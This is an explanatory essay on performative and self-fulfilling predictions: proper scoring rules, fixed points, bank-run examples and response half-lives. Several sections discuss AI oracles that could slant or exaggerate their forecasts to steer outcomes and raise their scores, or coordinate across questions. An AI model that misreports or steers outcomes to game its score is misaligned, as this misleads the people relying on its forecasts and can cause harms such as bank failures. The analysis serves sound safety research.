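# Self-fulfilling predictions when outcomes are scored soon after the answer

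## What it means for a forecast to influence the outcome it is scored on

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the event it describes. Suppose that on Monday a newspaper prints its forecaster's view that a local bank will probably fail by Friday. Depositors read it and withdraw their money. A bank lends out most of what it takes in, so if enough depositors come at once it runs out of cash, whether or not it was in trouble before the forecast. On Friday the newspaper scores the forecaster. If the bank has closed, the forecaster gets a good score for predicting a failure that the forecast helped to cause. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this case in which the forecaster is an AI system, but the problem is the same for a person.

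The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between giving the answer and when the outcome becomes fixed for scoring, which here is Monday to Friday. The *measurement window* is the period over which someone measures the outcome. "The bank fails at some point this week" has a five-day window, while "The bank's doors are open at noon on Friday" has nearly the same horizon but a window of an instant. A forecast of a share price can likewise refer to a single trade or to the average price over sixty seconds. The *resolution* is the official decision on what happened, which fixes the score. It is called *settlement* where money changes hands.

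Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for a prediction that changes the probability of the thing predicted. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the term to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence like "I apologize", which performs an act instead of describing one. Most later work concerns models whose data changes after deployment. The bank case is simpler, with one forecast, one outcome and one score.

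### How a score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a form of the quadratic (Brier) score in which a forecaster who states probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.

Take a forecaster who thinks the bank has a 30% chance of failing, and suppose for now that nobody reads the newspaper. Reporting 0.3 costs 0.49 if the bank fails and 0.09 if it survives, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. Reporting 0.1 costs 0.81 or 0.01, which also averages out at 0.25. So shading the number in either direction loses. If q is the true probability, the expected loss is

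$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest for a coin flip and zero for a certain outcome, and a forecaster who cannot affect the event cannot reduce it.

A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, define it as one under which stating the true distribution maximizes the expected score. It is *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on the same problem in 1956. In a letter to Martin Shubik from about 1981, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem involved someone paying a weatherman for advice, and that the first difficulty was choosing a payment that makes him state the probabilities he actually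 believes.

All of this assumes that q does not depend on the forecaster's choice of p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote McCarthy's fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. They note that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same without saying so. The assumption is safe for weather forecasts, since predicting rain does not affect whether it rains. But depositors respond to forecasts of bank failures, so the forecaster can influence q, and therefore q(1 − q).

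### Response functions and fixed points

The *response function* f(p) is the probability that the bank fails after the newspaper prints the forecast p. If nobody reads the newspaper, the bank is equally likely to fail whatever p is, so f is flat. The *influence strength*, α (alpha), is the slope of f, or how much the true probability changes per unit change in the forecast.

In Chan's simplest model, f is linear. The true probability after the forecast is a weighted average of the forecast, with weight α, and the probability without the forecast, with weight 1 − α. If the bank has a 20% chance of failing without a forecast and α is 0.5, a published forecast of 80% raises the chance of failure to 50%, which is still 30 percentage points below the forecast.

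A *fixed point* is a prediction that is accurate after its own effect is counted, so that f(p) = p. In the example just given, the only fixed point is 20%, but other response functions have several. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a curve for their bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a headline giving any of these numbers would be correct once printed. They reasonably treat fixed points as the standard of honesty in this setting, because a reader who wants to act on a number needs it to be right at the time of acting. A forecast can be a fixed point without influencing the outcome. If f is 30% whatever the forecast, then 30% is a fixed point and an ordinary correct forecast.

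Influence can also push the outcome away from the forecast, making the forecast *self-defeating*. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation service tells everyone leaving a concert that the back road is fastest, and the back road jams. In Chan's example, a near-certain forecast of an election victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home and narrows the result. In extreme cases no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which officials impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so every number the forecaster could give is wrong. This happens because of the sudden jump at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when f is continuous, at least one fixed point always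 exists.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement that the belief start out false and identify four elements. The prediction must have credentials, meaning that people treat it as credible. Somebody must employ it, by acting on it or relying on it. The system it is about must be sensitive to that employment, and the predicted outcome must be realized because of it. When a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail and depositors cause the failure by withdrawing their money, the credentials are the newspaper's reputation, the employment is the withdrawals, the sensitivity comes from the bank's thin cash reserve, and the realization is the bank's closure.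 A forecast with only the first three elements is performative but may still turn out false.

Their definition applies to a single realized outcome, while a fixed point concerns probabilities, so a forecast can meet the definition without being a fixed point. In the straight-line example, the forecast of 80% was inaccurate, but if the bank fails that week because of the withdrawals, the forecast was still a self-fulfilling prophecy. An observer who sees only the outcome cannot easily tell how much the forecast contributed to it, because that depends on what would have happened if nobody had printed the forecast.

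King and Mertens also distinguish a prediction's effect on the thing predicted from its effect on how that thing is measured. A forecaster's score can depend on this distinction, because it is based on whichever measure is used to resolve the question. For example, a computer system predicts that a neighbourhood will have high crime, and the police send more patrols. If the crime rate is a count of police reports, the patrols see more crime and the count goes up, even if crime itself hasn't changed. If an independent survey measures crime instead, the patrols may deter offenders and make the same prediction self-defeating.

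### Influence, incentive and steering

A forecast can influence its outcome without anyone wanting it to. If a bank's model rates a customer as a high default risk, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the case that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, the model learned from past records and did not account for this effect, and it underestimates the risk it has helped to raise.

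A forecaster has an incentive to influence the outcome only if one way of influencing it scores better than another. Rubi and Johannes give a small example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Suppose that announcing "80% chance of A" leads to an 80% chance of A, and announcing "30% chance of A" leads to a 30% chance. Both announcements are fixed points, so both are honest. Under the quadratic score, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for announcing 80% and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for announcing 30%. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score therefore announces 80%. A forecaster that only reports its estimate has no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on something else, perhaps which number it considered first.

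*Steering* means choosing an answer partly for its effect on the outcome that will determine the score. In this example, only the score-maximizing forecaster steers. Yet both forecasters may answer "80%", both would be right, and their accuracy records could look identical. King and Mertens describe the mistakes behind self-fulfilling prophecies as "errors without error signals". The outcome matches the forecast, so nobody looks for what went wrong.

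So far, the forecaster has influenced the outcome only through the answer itself. Some forecasters can also act separately, for instance by predicting that the bank will fail and then withdrawing a large deposit, or by trading to push a price towards their forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues reviewed the scoring-rule literature and found mostly this kind of manipulation, done after the prediction. The two kinds of influence call for different precautions. Banning forecasters from trading, for example, doesn't prevent a headline about the forecast from affecting the outcome. Part of the appeal of an AI system that only answers questions is that it can't trade or withdraw money, but its later answers can serve as separate acts. If a depositor asks it on Wednesday whether to move her savings, the reply could help Monday's forecast come true.

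### Why short horizons looked like a safeguard

Writers on AI safety call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*. Because it takes no other action, it seems easier to control than a system that does. Rubi and Johannes ask what an oracle might do if its objective were accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. An oracle that maximizes total accuracy gains from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes total error gains from receiving no more questions. Either has an incentive to slant its current answer to influence the future, and that incentive could last as long as the oracle expects to be in use.

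A *myopic forecaster* chooses each answer only to score well on that answer. It has no reason to accept a lower score now to get easier questions next year, or to use Wednesday's reply to make Monday's forecast come true. Rubi and Johannes think that myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous it is for a system to choose among fixed points. They find it plausible that ordinary training produces myopic forecasters by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this or make it more likely.

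The idea is older than its use in AI safety. Economists who study scoring rules have long restricted their guarantees to myopic forecasters, who care only about the score for their current report. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which a forecaster who also cares about later scores can gain by hiding information. An expert and the public are trying to predict a number, x. Each signal about x is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal probability, so anyone who sees one signal of each kind can average them to get x exactly. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, the expert receives another on Tuesday, and x is revealed on Wednesday. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public works out x on Monday and gets the credit. If he hides his signal, he has a 75% chance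 of being able to announce x himself on Tuesday. A myopic expert would report honestly on Sunday, because he would care only about that day's score.

Nobody in Ban's example can change x. The expert distorts his report to protect a later score, so a myopic expert, who ignores later scores, would have no reason to distort it. Ban states that proper scoring rules make a forecaster truthful provided that any longer-term effects of the prediction are ignored. Myopia in this sense limits which scores count for the forecaster, but it doesn't determine whether a forecast can affect its own outcome before it is scored.

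A second, separate argument for short horizons is that they leave less time for a forecast to affect the outcome. This argument has been used in practice outside AI. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 forecasting project, by Bracher and colleagues (2021), that kept to short horizons because changes in public health measures not yet known at the time of the forecast would hardly affect case numbers so soon. The hope was that f would be nearly flat, so the approach did not depend on the forecasters being indifferent.

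Drawing on both arguments, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that cares only about the state of the world a short time ahead, but they are not optimistic about using it for safe predictions. If its reward depends on how its unresolved forecasts look at the end of the period, an answer can change that outlook immediately, however short the period is. If the reward depends only on resolved forecasts, the incentive to manipulate remains, and the designer has to hope that the system has no time to act on it. The system could then predict little beyond the period, unless someone could chain many short forecasts into a long one.

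They also describe how a myopic system could still coordinate across questions. It might treat its own answer as evidence of how it answers other questions, and so give a slightly worse answer now because doing so would suggest that its other answers are helping this one. The risk is greatest when the system expects more questions before this one resolves, so a shorter horizon should reduce it.

The case this section began with can still occur when the forecaster is myopic and the horizon is short. Even if the newspaper's forecaster doesn't care about next week's score or any later one, the depositors have from Monday to Friday to act, and moving money out of an account online takes a few minutes. This leaves the question of what happens to the forecaster's incentives when an answer takes effect before it is scored.

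## Why a single scored answer is enough to create the incentive

A forecaster that cares only about the score for its current answer can still gain by influencing the outcome. When readers react to the forecast, its announcement changes both the penalty for misreporting and how unpredictable the event is. Write S(p, q) for the expected score from announcing p when the true probability is q. A weather forecaster chooses p to maximize S(p, q), where q does not depend on p. The newspaper's forecaster chooses p to maximize S(p, f(p)), where f(p) is the true probability once readers have reacted to p. That expression includes no later questions or scores.

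### A worked example with two outcomes

Suppose the bank has a 70% chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing, and every ten percentage points that the newspaper adds to that figure raise the true chance by three. Then α is 0.3 and the only fixed point is 70%. This is the straight-line response from the previous section. With p* for the fixed point, it reads

$$f(p) = p^* + \alpha(p - p^*).$$

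If the forecaster prints 71% instead of 70%, the true chance of failure, q, rises to 70.3%. The forecast is now wrong by 0.7 of a percentage point, and the quadratic score squares that error, so the penalty is only about 0.00005. But failure has also become slightly more predictable, so q(1 − q) falls from 0.2100 to 0.2088. This reduction is about 25 times the penalty. The next point of exaggeration helps slightly less, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, and at 85% the forecaster has nothing more to gain.

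| Forecast printed | True chance of failure | Penalty for misreporting | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 75% | 71.5% | 0.0012 | 0.2038 | 0.2050 |
| 80% | 73.0% | 0.0049 | 0.1971 | 0.2020 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | 0.2010 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 0.0196 | 0.1824 | 0.2020 |
| 100% | 79.0% | 0.0441 | 0.1659 | 0.2100 |

So a report of 85% maximizes the expected score, and the true probability of failure after publishing it is 74.5%. In the last row, a forecaster who announces certain failure expects exactly the same score as an honest one, even though the bank has a 21% chance of surviving.

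The general case takes only a little algebra. Substituting the straight line into the expected loss from the previous section, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), gives

$$p^*(1-p^*) \;-\; 2\alpha\left(p^*-\tfrac12\right)(p-p^*) \;+\; (1-2\alpha)(p-p^*)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from honesty. The second is the benefit of pushing the outcome away from 50%, which grows in proportion to the exaggeration. The third grows with its square. When α is below 1/2 the whole expression is a U-shaped curve in p, with its lowest point at

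$$p = p^* + \frac{\alpha\left(p^*-\tfrac12\right)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

At that report, the gap between forecast and truth is

$$p - f(p) = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(p^*-\tfrac12\right)}{1-2\alpha},$$

and the loss is lower than the honest loss by α²(p* − ½)²/(1 − 2α). With p* = 0.7 and α = 0.3, these come to a gap of 10.5 percentage points and a saving of 0.009, as in the table. If the formula for p gives a number above 1 or below 0, the forecaster announces 100% or 0%.

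This derivation is original, but a formula from Chan provides an independent check. It gives the best report in a model where a forecaster can also be penalized after a failed audit, and it reduces to the formula above when the audit penalty is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic score that equals one minus twice the loss used here, so the gain over honesty is twice as large on their scale, 2α²(p* − ½)²/(1 − 2α), or 0.018 in the example.

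The forecaster exaggerates toward whichever outcome is already more likely. If the honest forecast is 30%, it reports 15%, which lowers the event's true chance to 25.5%. If the honest forecast is exactly 50%, a small shift in either direction doesn't improve the score, and the honest forecast is optimal.

When α is negative, the forecast's influence is self-defeating and the distortion reverses. With p* = 0.7 and α = −0.3, the best report is about 66%, which leaves the true chance at about 71%. The forecaster understates its confidence because doing so makes the event more predictable. Chan finds the same pull towards the middle in a different model, where extreme forecasts push the true probability towards 50%.

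These formulas don't include the horizon. With the same α of 0.3, the best report would be 85% whether Monday's forecast resolved on Friday or in five minutes. A shorter horizon can reduce the incentive only by making f flatter.

The incentive in the example is small, since the forecaster cuts its expected loss by only about 4%. With α at 0.1, it would report 72.5% when the true probability was 70.25%, and would save 0.0005, or about a quarter of one percent of its expected loss. As α falls, the distortion shrinks roughly in proportion to α, and the saving shrinks roughly in proportion to α squared. A perfect maximizer would still distort its forecast to save 0.0005, but a human forecaster, or a learning system that sees only noisy scores, might never notice the gain.

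The calculation also assumes that the forecaster takes its own influence into account. Its forecast depends on what it believes about f, even if that belief is wrong. A forecaster that wrongly thought nobody read the newspaper would print its honest estimate. If nobody read the newspaper but the forecaster thought α was 0.3, it would print 85% for an event with a 70% chance and get a worse score.

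### The bank run with several accurate forecasts

A straight line with a slope below 1 has only one fixed point. The bank-run curve that Oesterheld and colleagues draw has three, and its formula is

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

At 10%, 60% and 90% one of the brackets is zero, so f(p) = p. They give the curve and its fixed points but not the scores, which can be calculated from these. The last column uses their scale, on which higher is better and a perfect forecast scores 1.

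| Forecast printed | True chance of a run | Expected loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.892 |

A forecaster that restricted itself to accurate forecasts would reject 60% and be indifferent between 10% and 90%. A forecaster that maximizes its score without that restriction announces that a run is certain, and a run then has a 94.6% chance of happening. Its best option among low forecasts is about 3%, which scores 0.844.

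The quadratic score treats runs and non-runs alike, so the forecaster has no preference about the bank itself. It must favor a run because of how depositors respond to its forecast. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% makes a run 4.6 percentage points more likely, while lowering it from 10% to 3% makes a run only 1.8 points less likely, because depositors in this example respond less to reassurance than to alarm. If the response curve were flatter at high forecasts and steeper at low ones, the same forecaster under the same score would reassure depositors.

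The curve is invented, not fitted to a real bank run, but it doesn't require an extreme response to the forecast. Its slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point and 0.64 at the 90% fixed point, so near both points the true probability moves less than the forecast does.

### Other scoring rules

One might suspect that the quadratic score is to blame and that a better proper scoring rule would remove the incentive. A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007 explains why no strictly proper rule can do so in general. Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports q when q is the truth. For the quadratic loss used above, G(q) is −q(1 − q), a bowl with its lowest point at 50%. The theorem states that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no straight stretches, and the expected score has the form

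$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)(q-p).$$

The right-hand side is the tangent line to the bowl at p, evaluated at q. A tangent to a bowl lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so if q is fixed, any report other than q scores less. The same curvature means that an honest forecaster scores higher at some true probabilities than at others, so a forecaster that can influence the outcome has an incentive to move the true probability to where it scores higher.

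Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this result. They show that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point other than absolute certainty, some response function makes that fixed point the only accurate forecast but lets another forecast score higher. Their proof starts with the extreme case where every forecast comes true, so f(p) = p and all forecasts are accurate. Since G is bowl-shaped, some forecast p′ then scores strictly better than the chosen point p*. They then tilt f very slightly towards p*, which makes p* the only fixed point and p′ slightly inaccurate. Because the expected score varies continuously with f, the score of p′ also changes only slightly, so with a small enough tilt p′ still beats p*.

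That could in principle be a rare accident, so they also ask how often it happens. If p is a score-maximizing report strictly between 0 and 1, then a small change to it must not improve the score, which requires

$$\bigl(p - f(p)\bigr)\,G''(p) = f'(p)\,G'(p).$$

For the report to be accurate, the left side must be zero. This requires either f′(p) = 0, so that readers don't react to small changes in the forecast at that point, or G′(p) = 0, which under the quadratic score happens only at 50%. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for f drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability one no score-maximizing report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point. The smoothness condition excludes distributions that give an exactly flat f nonzero probability. The theorem is therefore no reason to distrust weather forecasts, since they don't affect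 the weather and so their f is flat. It also doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both optimal and accurate if issuing them makes the predicted outcome certain.

Chan has a related result for two particular response functions, one self-fulfilling and one self-defeating. For every strictly proper rule, the honest report is not even a local optimum unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. This holds even if the forecaster expects an audit penalty, however severe, because the penalty in the model grows smoothly from zero. A tiny misreport carries almost no risk of punishment, for the same reason that going from 70% to 71% barely lowered the expected score above.

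### How inaccurate the reports can be

The same equation limits the gap between report and truth to at most the influence strength times the ratio of G′ to G″, which is how fast the honest score rises at that point relative to how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting there. Under the quadratic score, this ratio is the distance of the report from 50%. With α = 0.3, a report of 85% is therefore off by 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 percentage points.

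No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so the gap can never exceed α/2. With α = 0.3, that limit is 15 points. A forecaster reaches it when the honest forecast is about 79%, because it then reports 100% and the true probability is 85%. Oesterheld and colleagues state the limit as α/√2 because they measure inaccuracy by Euclidean (L2) distance, the square root of the summed squared errors over all outcomes. With two outcomes, this is √2 times the error in a single probability. They computed the worst case across all possible fixed points and found that it equals the limit for every α up to 0.5, so even when α is small, some fixed points lead to fairly inaccurate reports.

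The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, does better on this measure. The bound given by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the largest possible gap is about 0.22α, less than half the quadratic figure. In the example with p* = 0.7 and α = 0.3, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 79.5%, while the true probability is about 72.8%. The logarithmic score also never rewards announcing certainty unless the event is certain, since a wrong forecast of 100% would score negative infinity. However, in Chan's numerical comparison, the logarithmic score leads to larger distortions than the quadratic one when extreme forecasts are self-defeating. For forecasts with only two outcomes, specially designed rules can make the gap as small as one likes, but they have a drawback that a later section describes.

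For questions with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues ran a simulation with five possible outcomes and 1,000 random linear response functions. For each function, they searched for the report with the best quadratic score, abandoning 52 searches that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948 runs, the mean L2 inaccuracy was 0.100, about the size of the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The inaccuracy was below 0.042 in a quarter of the runs and above 0.138 in another quarter. It was usually far below the theoretical limit based on influence strength alone, with an average gap of 0.404.

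Stronger influence went with larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.31. Error correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41, with how far the honest forecast (the fixed point) was from giving all five outcomes equal probability. This fits the two-outcome formula, in which the gap depends on both α and the distance of p* from 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the setting as a toy model and the results as an initial estimate. The random functions don't represent any particular audience, so the average of 0.100 doesn't show how wrong a typical published forecast is. The simulation is better evidence that errors of several points can occur without a carefully chosen example.

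### Inaccurate reports and steered outcomes

In the 70% example, a reader might object that the forecaster prints 85% when the bank's true chance of failing is 74.5%, and that it raises that chance from 70% to 74.5%.

A reader could in principle correct for the misreporting. Over many similar forecasts, events that the newspaper put at 85% would happen about 74.5% of the time, which would look like ordinary overconfidence to anyone keeping records. Someone who knew α could calculate the true probability by subtracting α times the announced figure's distance from 50%. This doesn't work when the forecaster announces 100%, because many different true probabilities can lead to that announcement. Correcting the printed number also doesn't remove the extra 4.5 points of risk, which are already present when the reader makes the correction.

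When a forecaster has more influence over the outcome, its forecast can be more accurate even though it shifts the outcome further. If the honest forecast is 70%, the forecaster announces 100% whenever α is 0.375 or more. At α = 0.5, this raises the true probability of failure to 85%, so the forecast is 15 points off. At α = 0.9, the true probability rises to 97%, so the forecast is only 3 points off and looks much better judged by accuracy alone, but the bank is now 27 points more likely to fail than if the newspaper had printed nothing.

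Oesterheld and colleagues give a more extreme example in their appendix. The true chance of failure is 80% after any forecast of 80% or more, and below that it falls with the forecast at a slope of 0.97. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces, called the fixed point, is 80%, which has an expected quadratic loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0% brings the true chance down to 2.4%, for an expected loss of 0.024. A score-maximizing forecaster therefore reports 0%, which is only 2.4 points from the resulting chance but 80 points from the fixed point. They use this kind of function to prove that when the slope can be arbitrarily close to 1, no scoring rule places a useful limit on how far the best-scoring report can be from the fixed point.

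In this case the steering saves the bank, but the forecaster would have steered towards failure just as readily if depositors had reacted the other way. A score that treats the two outcomes alike rewards predictability, whether the predictable outcome is good or bad for everyone else.

Requiring accuracy wouldn't remove this preference. Even if a forecaster may announce only fixed points, a strictly proper score still ranks them, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring one never lies between two others. With fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, no strictly proper rule makes 60% the best choice. A symmetric rule scores 10% and 90% equally, but an asymmetric rule could break the tie, and one that gives higher scores to higher probabilities of a run would favour 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such preferences undesirable even when the forecasts are approximately accurate.

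This argument applies to a forecaster that chooses its report and the resulting probability together. A second kind of forecaster takes the current probability as given, reports it, sees the probability change, and reports again. It can settle on a fixed point without preferring that point to any other. Whether a trained system behaves like the first or the second depends on the training method, which a later section covers.

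### Accurate public forecasts can exist without scoring best

Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies led social scientists in the 1950s to debate a more basic question, whether a public forecast about people can be accurate at all if they change their behaviour on hearing it. If a forecaster privately worked out what would happen and then published it, publication would change the outcome, and publishing a revised forecast would change it again. It was not obvious that this process had to end.

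Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that an accurate public forecast can exist, and Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion in the same year for election polls that affect how people vote. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out both arguments. Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for an ordinary commodity. A published price forecast P affects what suppliers expect, and their expectations affect the resulting market price R(P), where R plays the same role as the response function f. If R is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one forecast is accurate, meaning R(P) = P.

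For a single probability, a graph of f(p) against p shows why. The diagonal is the line where the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A curve with no breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and any p where it does is an accurate forecast.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), subtitled "A refutation", disputes Simon's argument. Continuity is less of a worry for probabilities, which can change smoothly even when the event is all or nothing, than for election results, which change in steps of one vote. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit in a general model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow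 class of data.

Palacio-Vera adds that an accurate forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. To calculate it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the announcement. Their degree of belief affects R and therefore the accurate forecast, so a newspaper that has just lost some of its readers' trust would have to recalculate.

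Brouwer's theorem establishes that the curve meets the diagonal, so an accurate forecast exists. The theorem doesn't involve scores, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster would want to publish that forecast. A score-maximizing forecaster compares every point on the curve, and the best-scoring one is usually off the diagonal. In the 70% example, the forecaster knows the only accurate forecast but still publishes 85%.

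Palacio-Vera comes close to this case when discussing situations like bank runs, where people do what they expect others to do. A forecaster who knew exactly how much the public would believe an announcement could publish a false forecast while privately holding a correct one. The newspaper's forecaster is in that position when it prints 85% but privately expects 74.5%. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know how people will respond to find the accurate forecast, and the same knowledge is enough to find the forecast that scores better.

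## How much influence is left when the deadline comes sooner

A shorter deadline weakens the incentive to exaggerate only by lowering the influence strength, α. If the newspaper scores its forecaster on Tuesday instead of Friday, α falls only to the extent that depositors would have reacted between those two days. The size of the drop depends on how long a forecast takes to have its effect, which can be anything from minutes to months.

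### From the forecast to the outcome

Suppose the newspaper publishes its bank forecast at 6 a.m. on Monday. Some depositors read it at breakfast, others hear about it from a colleague in the afternoon, and many never hear about it. Some of those who hear about it believe it, and some of the believers order a transfer. The bank runs short of cash once it has paid out enough, and regulators may take another day to close it. The forecast doesn't change the outcome the newspaper measures until the bank closes.

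The share of depositors who get through all these stages determines how large α can become, and the time they take determines how much of it counts by a given deadline. A deadline of noon on Monday excludes the depositor who reads the paper that evening, but not the one who moved her savings at 7 a.m. The evening reader can still withdraw her money and harm the bank, but too late to affect the forecaster's score.

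The slowest stage matters most. If most depositors hear the news in the evening, a banking app that cuts transfer time from an hour to a minute barely changes how much money is transferred before noon.

### A half-life model

A simple model puts numbers on this. It is original, and its inputs are illustrative, not estimates for a real bank. Let h be the horizon and α_max the influence strength once everyone who is going to react has done so. The half-life τ (tau) is the time in which half of the remaining reaction arrives, so half has arrived after one half-life and three quarters after two:

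$$\alpha(h) = \alpha_{\max}\left(1 - 2^{-h/\tau}\right).$$

The table uses the same values as the earlier example, α_max = 0.3 and an honest forecast of 70%, and the same formulas for the best report, the gap between report and truth, and the reduction in expected loss.

| Half-life of the response | Deadline | α | Best report | Gap (percentage points) | Saving in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
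| One day | One week | 0.298 | 84.7% | 10.3 | 0.0088 |
| One day | One day | 0.150 | 74.3% | 3.6 | 0.0013 |
| One day | One hour | 0.009 | 70.2% | 0.2 | 0.000003 |
| Five minutes | One day | 0.300 | 85.0% | 10.5 | 0.0090 |
| Five minutes | One hour | 0.300 | 85.0% | 10.5 | 0.0090 |
| Five minutes | One minute | 0.039 | 70.8% | 0.8 | 0.00007 |

The fraction of the maximum influence that remains depends only on the ratio of the deadline h to the half-life τ. To cut α to a tenth of its maximum, the deadline has to be about 15% of the half-life. If the half-life is a day, moving the deadline from one week to one hour removes about 97% of the influence. If the half-life is five minutes, the same change removes almost nothing, because twelve half-lives pass within the hour. Reducing α to 0.009 would then require a deadline of 12.5 seconds.

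The gain from exaggerating falls much faster than the inaccuracy. Between the first row and the third, the gap shrinks by a factor of 60, while the saving shrinks by a factor of about 3,000. The change in the bank's true chance of failure also shrinks by a factor of about 3,000, from 4.4 percentage points to 0.0015. None of these reaches zero in the model.

Whether a less than perfect forecaster would act on such small gains depends on how it learns about them. Individual scores vary by luck, and for an event with a 70% chance the quadratic loss has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A forecaster that learned only by comparing average scores would need roughly 440 forecasts before the random variation in its average was as small as the gain in the first row, about 20,000 for the second row, and nearly 4 billion for the third. A forecaster that knew enough about its readers to calculate the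 gain wouldn't need any.

The weakest part of the model is the curve's assumption that the reaction is fastest immediately after publication. If readers must go through two stages of equal average length, and half of them still finish within a day, only 0.2% of the reaction arrives in the first hour, compared with 2.8% in the model. If nobody can act for the first hour, perhaps because the payment system is closed, α is zero during that hour.

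### How fast banks, drivers and voters respond

Silicon Valley Bank announced a plan to raise capital on the afternoon of Wednesday, March 8, 2023. By Friday morning it was insolvent and under government control, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Bank runs used to be slow. The digital era sped them up* (2023). Axios' *The largest bank run in history* (2023) puts Thursday's withdrawals at $42 billion, or $4.2 billion an hour for ten hours.

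Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in March 2023, and customers had scheduled withdrawals of another 62% for the next day, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). Among the older runs it covers, Continental Illinois lost 30% of its funding in ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost 10.1% of its deposits in 16 days in 2008.

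The half-life curve fits the run on Silicon Valley Bank badly. If 87% of deposits were to leave within two days and all depositors would eventually have reacted, the curve would put 64% of withdrawals on the first day, but the actual figure was 25%. A run can accelerate because depositors who see others withdrawing have another reason to withdraw. This suggests that a deadline early in a run removes more of the reaction than the curve implies.

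A bank can fail long before it loses half its deposits. In 2008, supervisors worried that Citibank would run out of available cash if it lost 7.2% of its deposits. They feared losses of 2% a day, which would have exhausted the cash in three and a half days. At the pace of withdrawals on the Thursday of Silicon Valley Bank's run, it would have taken about three hours.

The bank's own announcement triggered this run, so the figures measure how fast depositors can act on bad news, not how many would act on a newspaper's forecast. They also don't show that smartphones caused the speed. As the St. Louis Fed points out, large companies could already withdraw money electronically in the late 1970s, and later technology probably saved smaller depositors a day or two at most. It gives more weight to the fact that Silicon Valley Bank's customers shared venture capital backers, who advised them to leave,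 and that the customers talked to each other during the run. On this account, depositors mainly became faster at hearing and believing the news, and an estimate of τ based only on the speed of bank transfers would miss that change.

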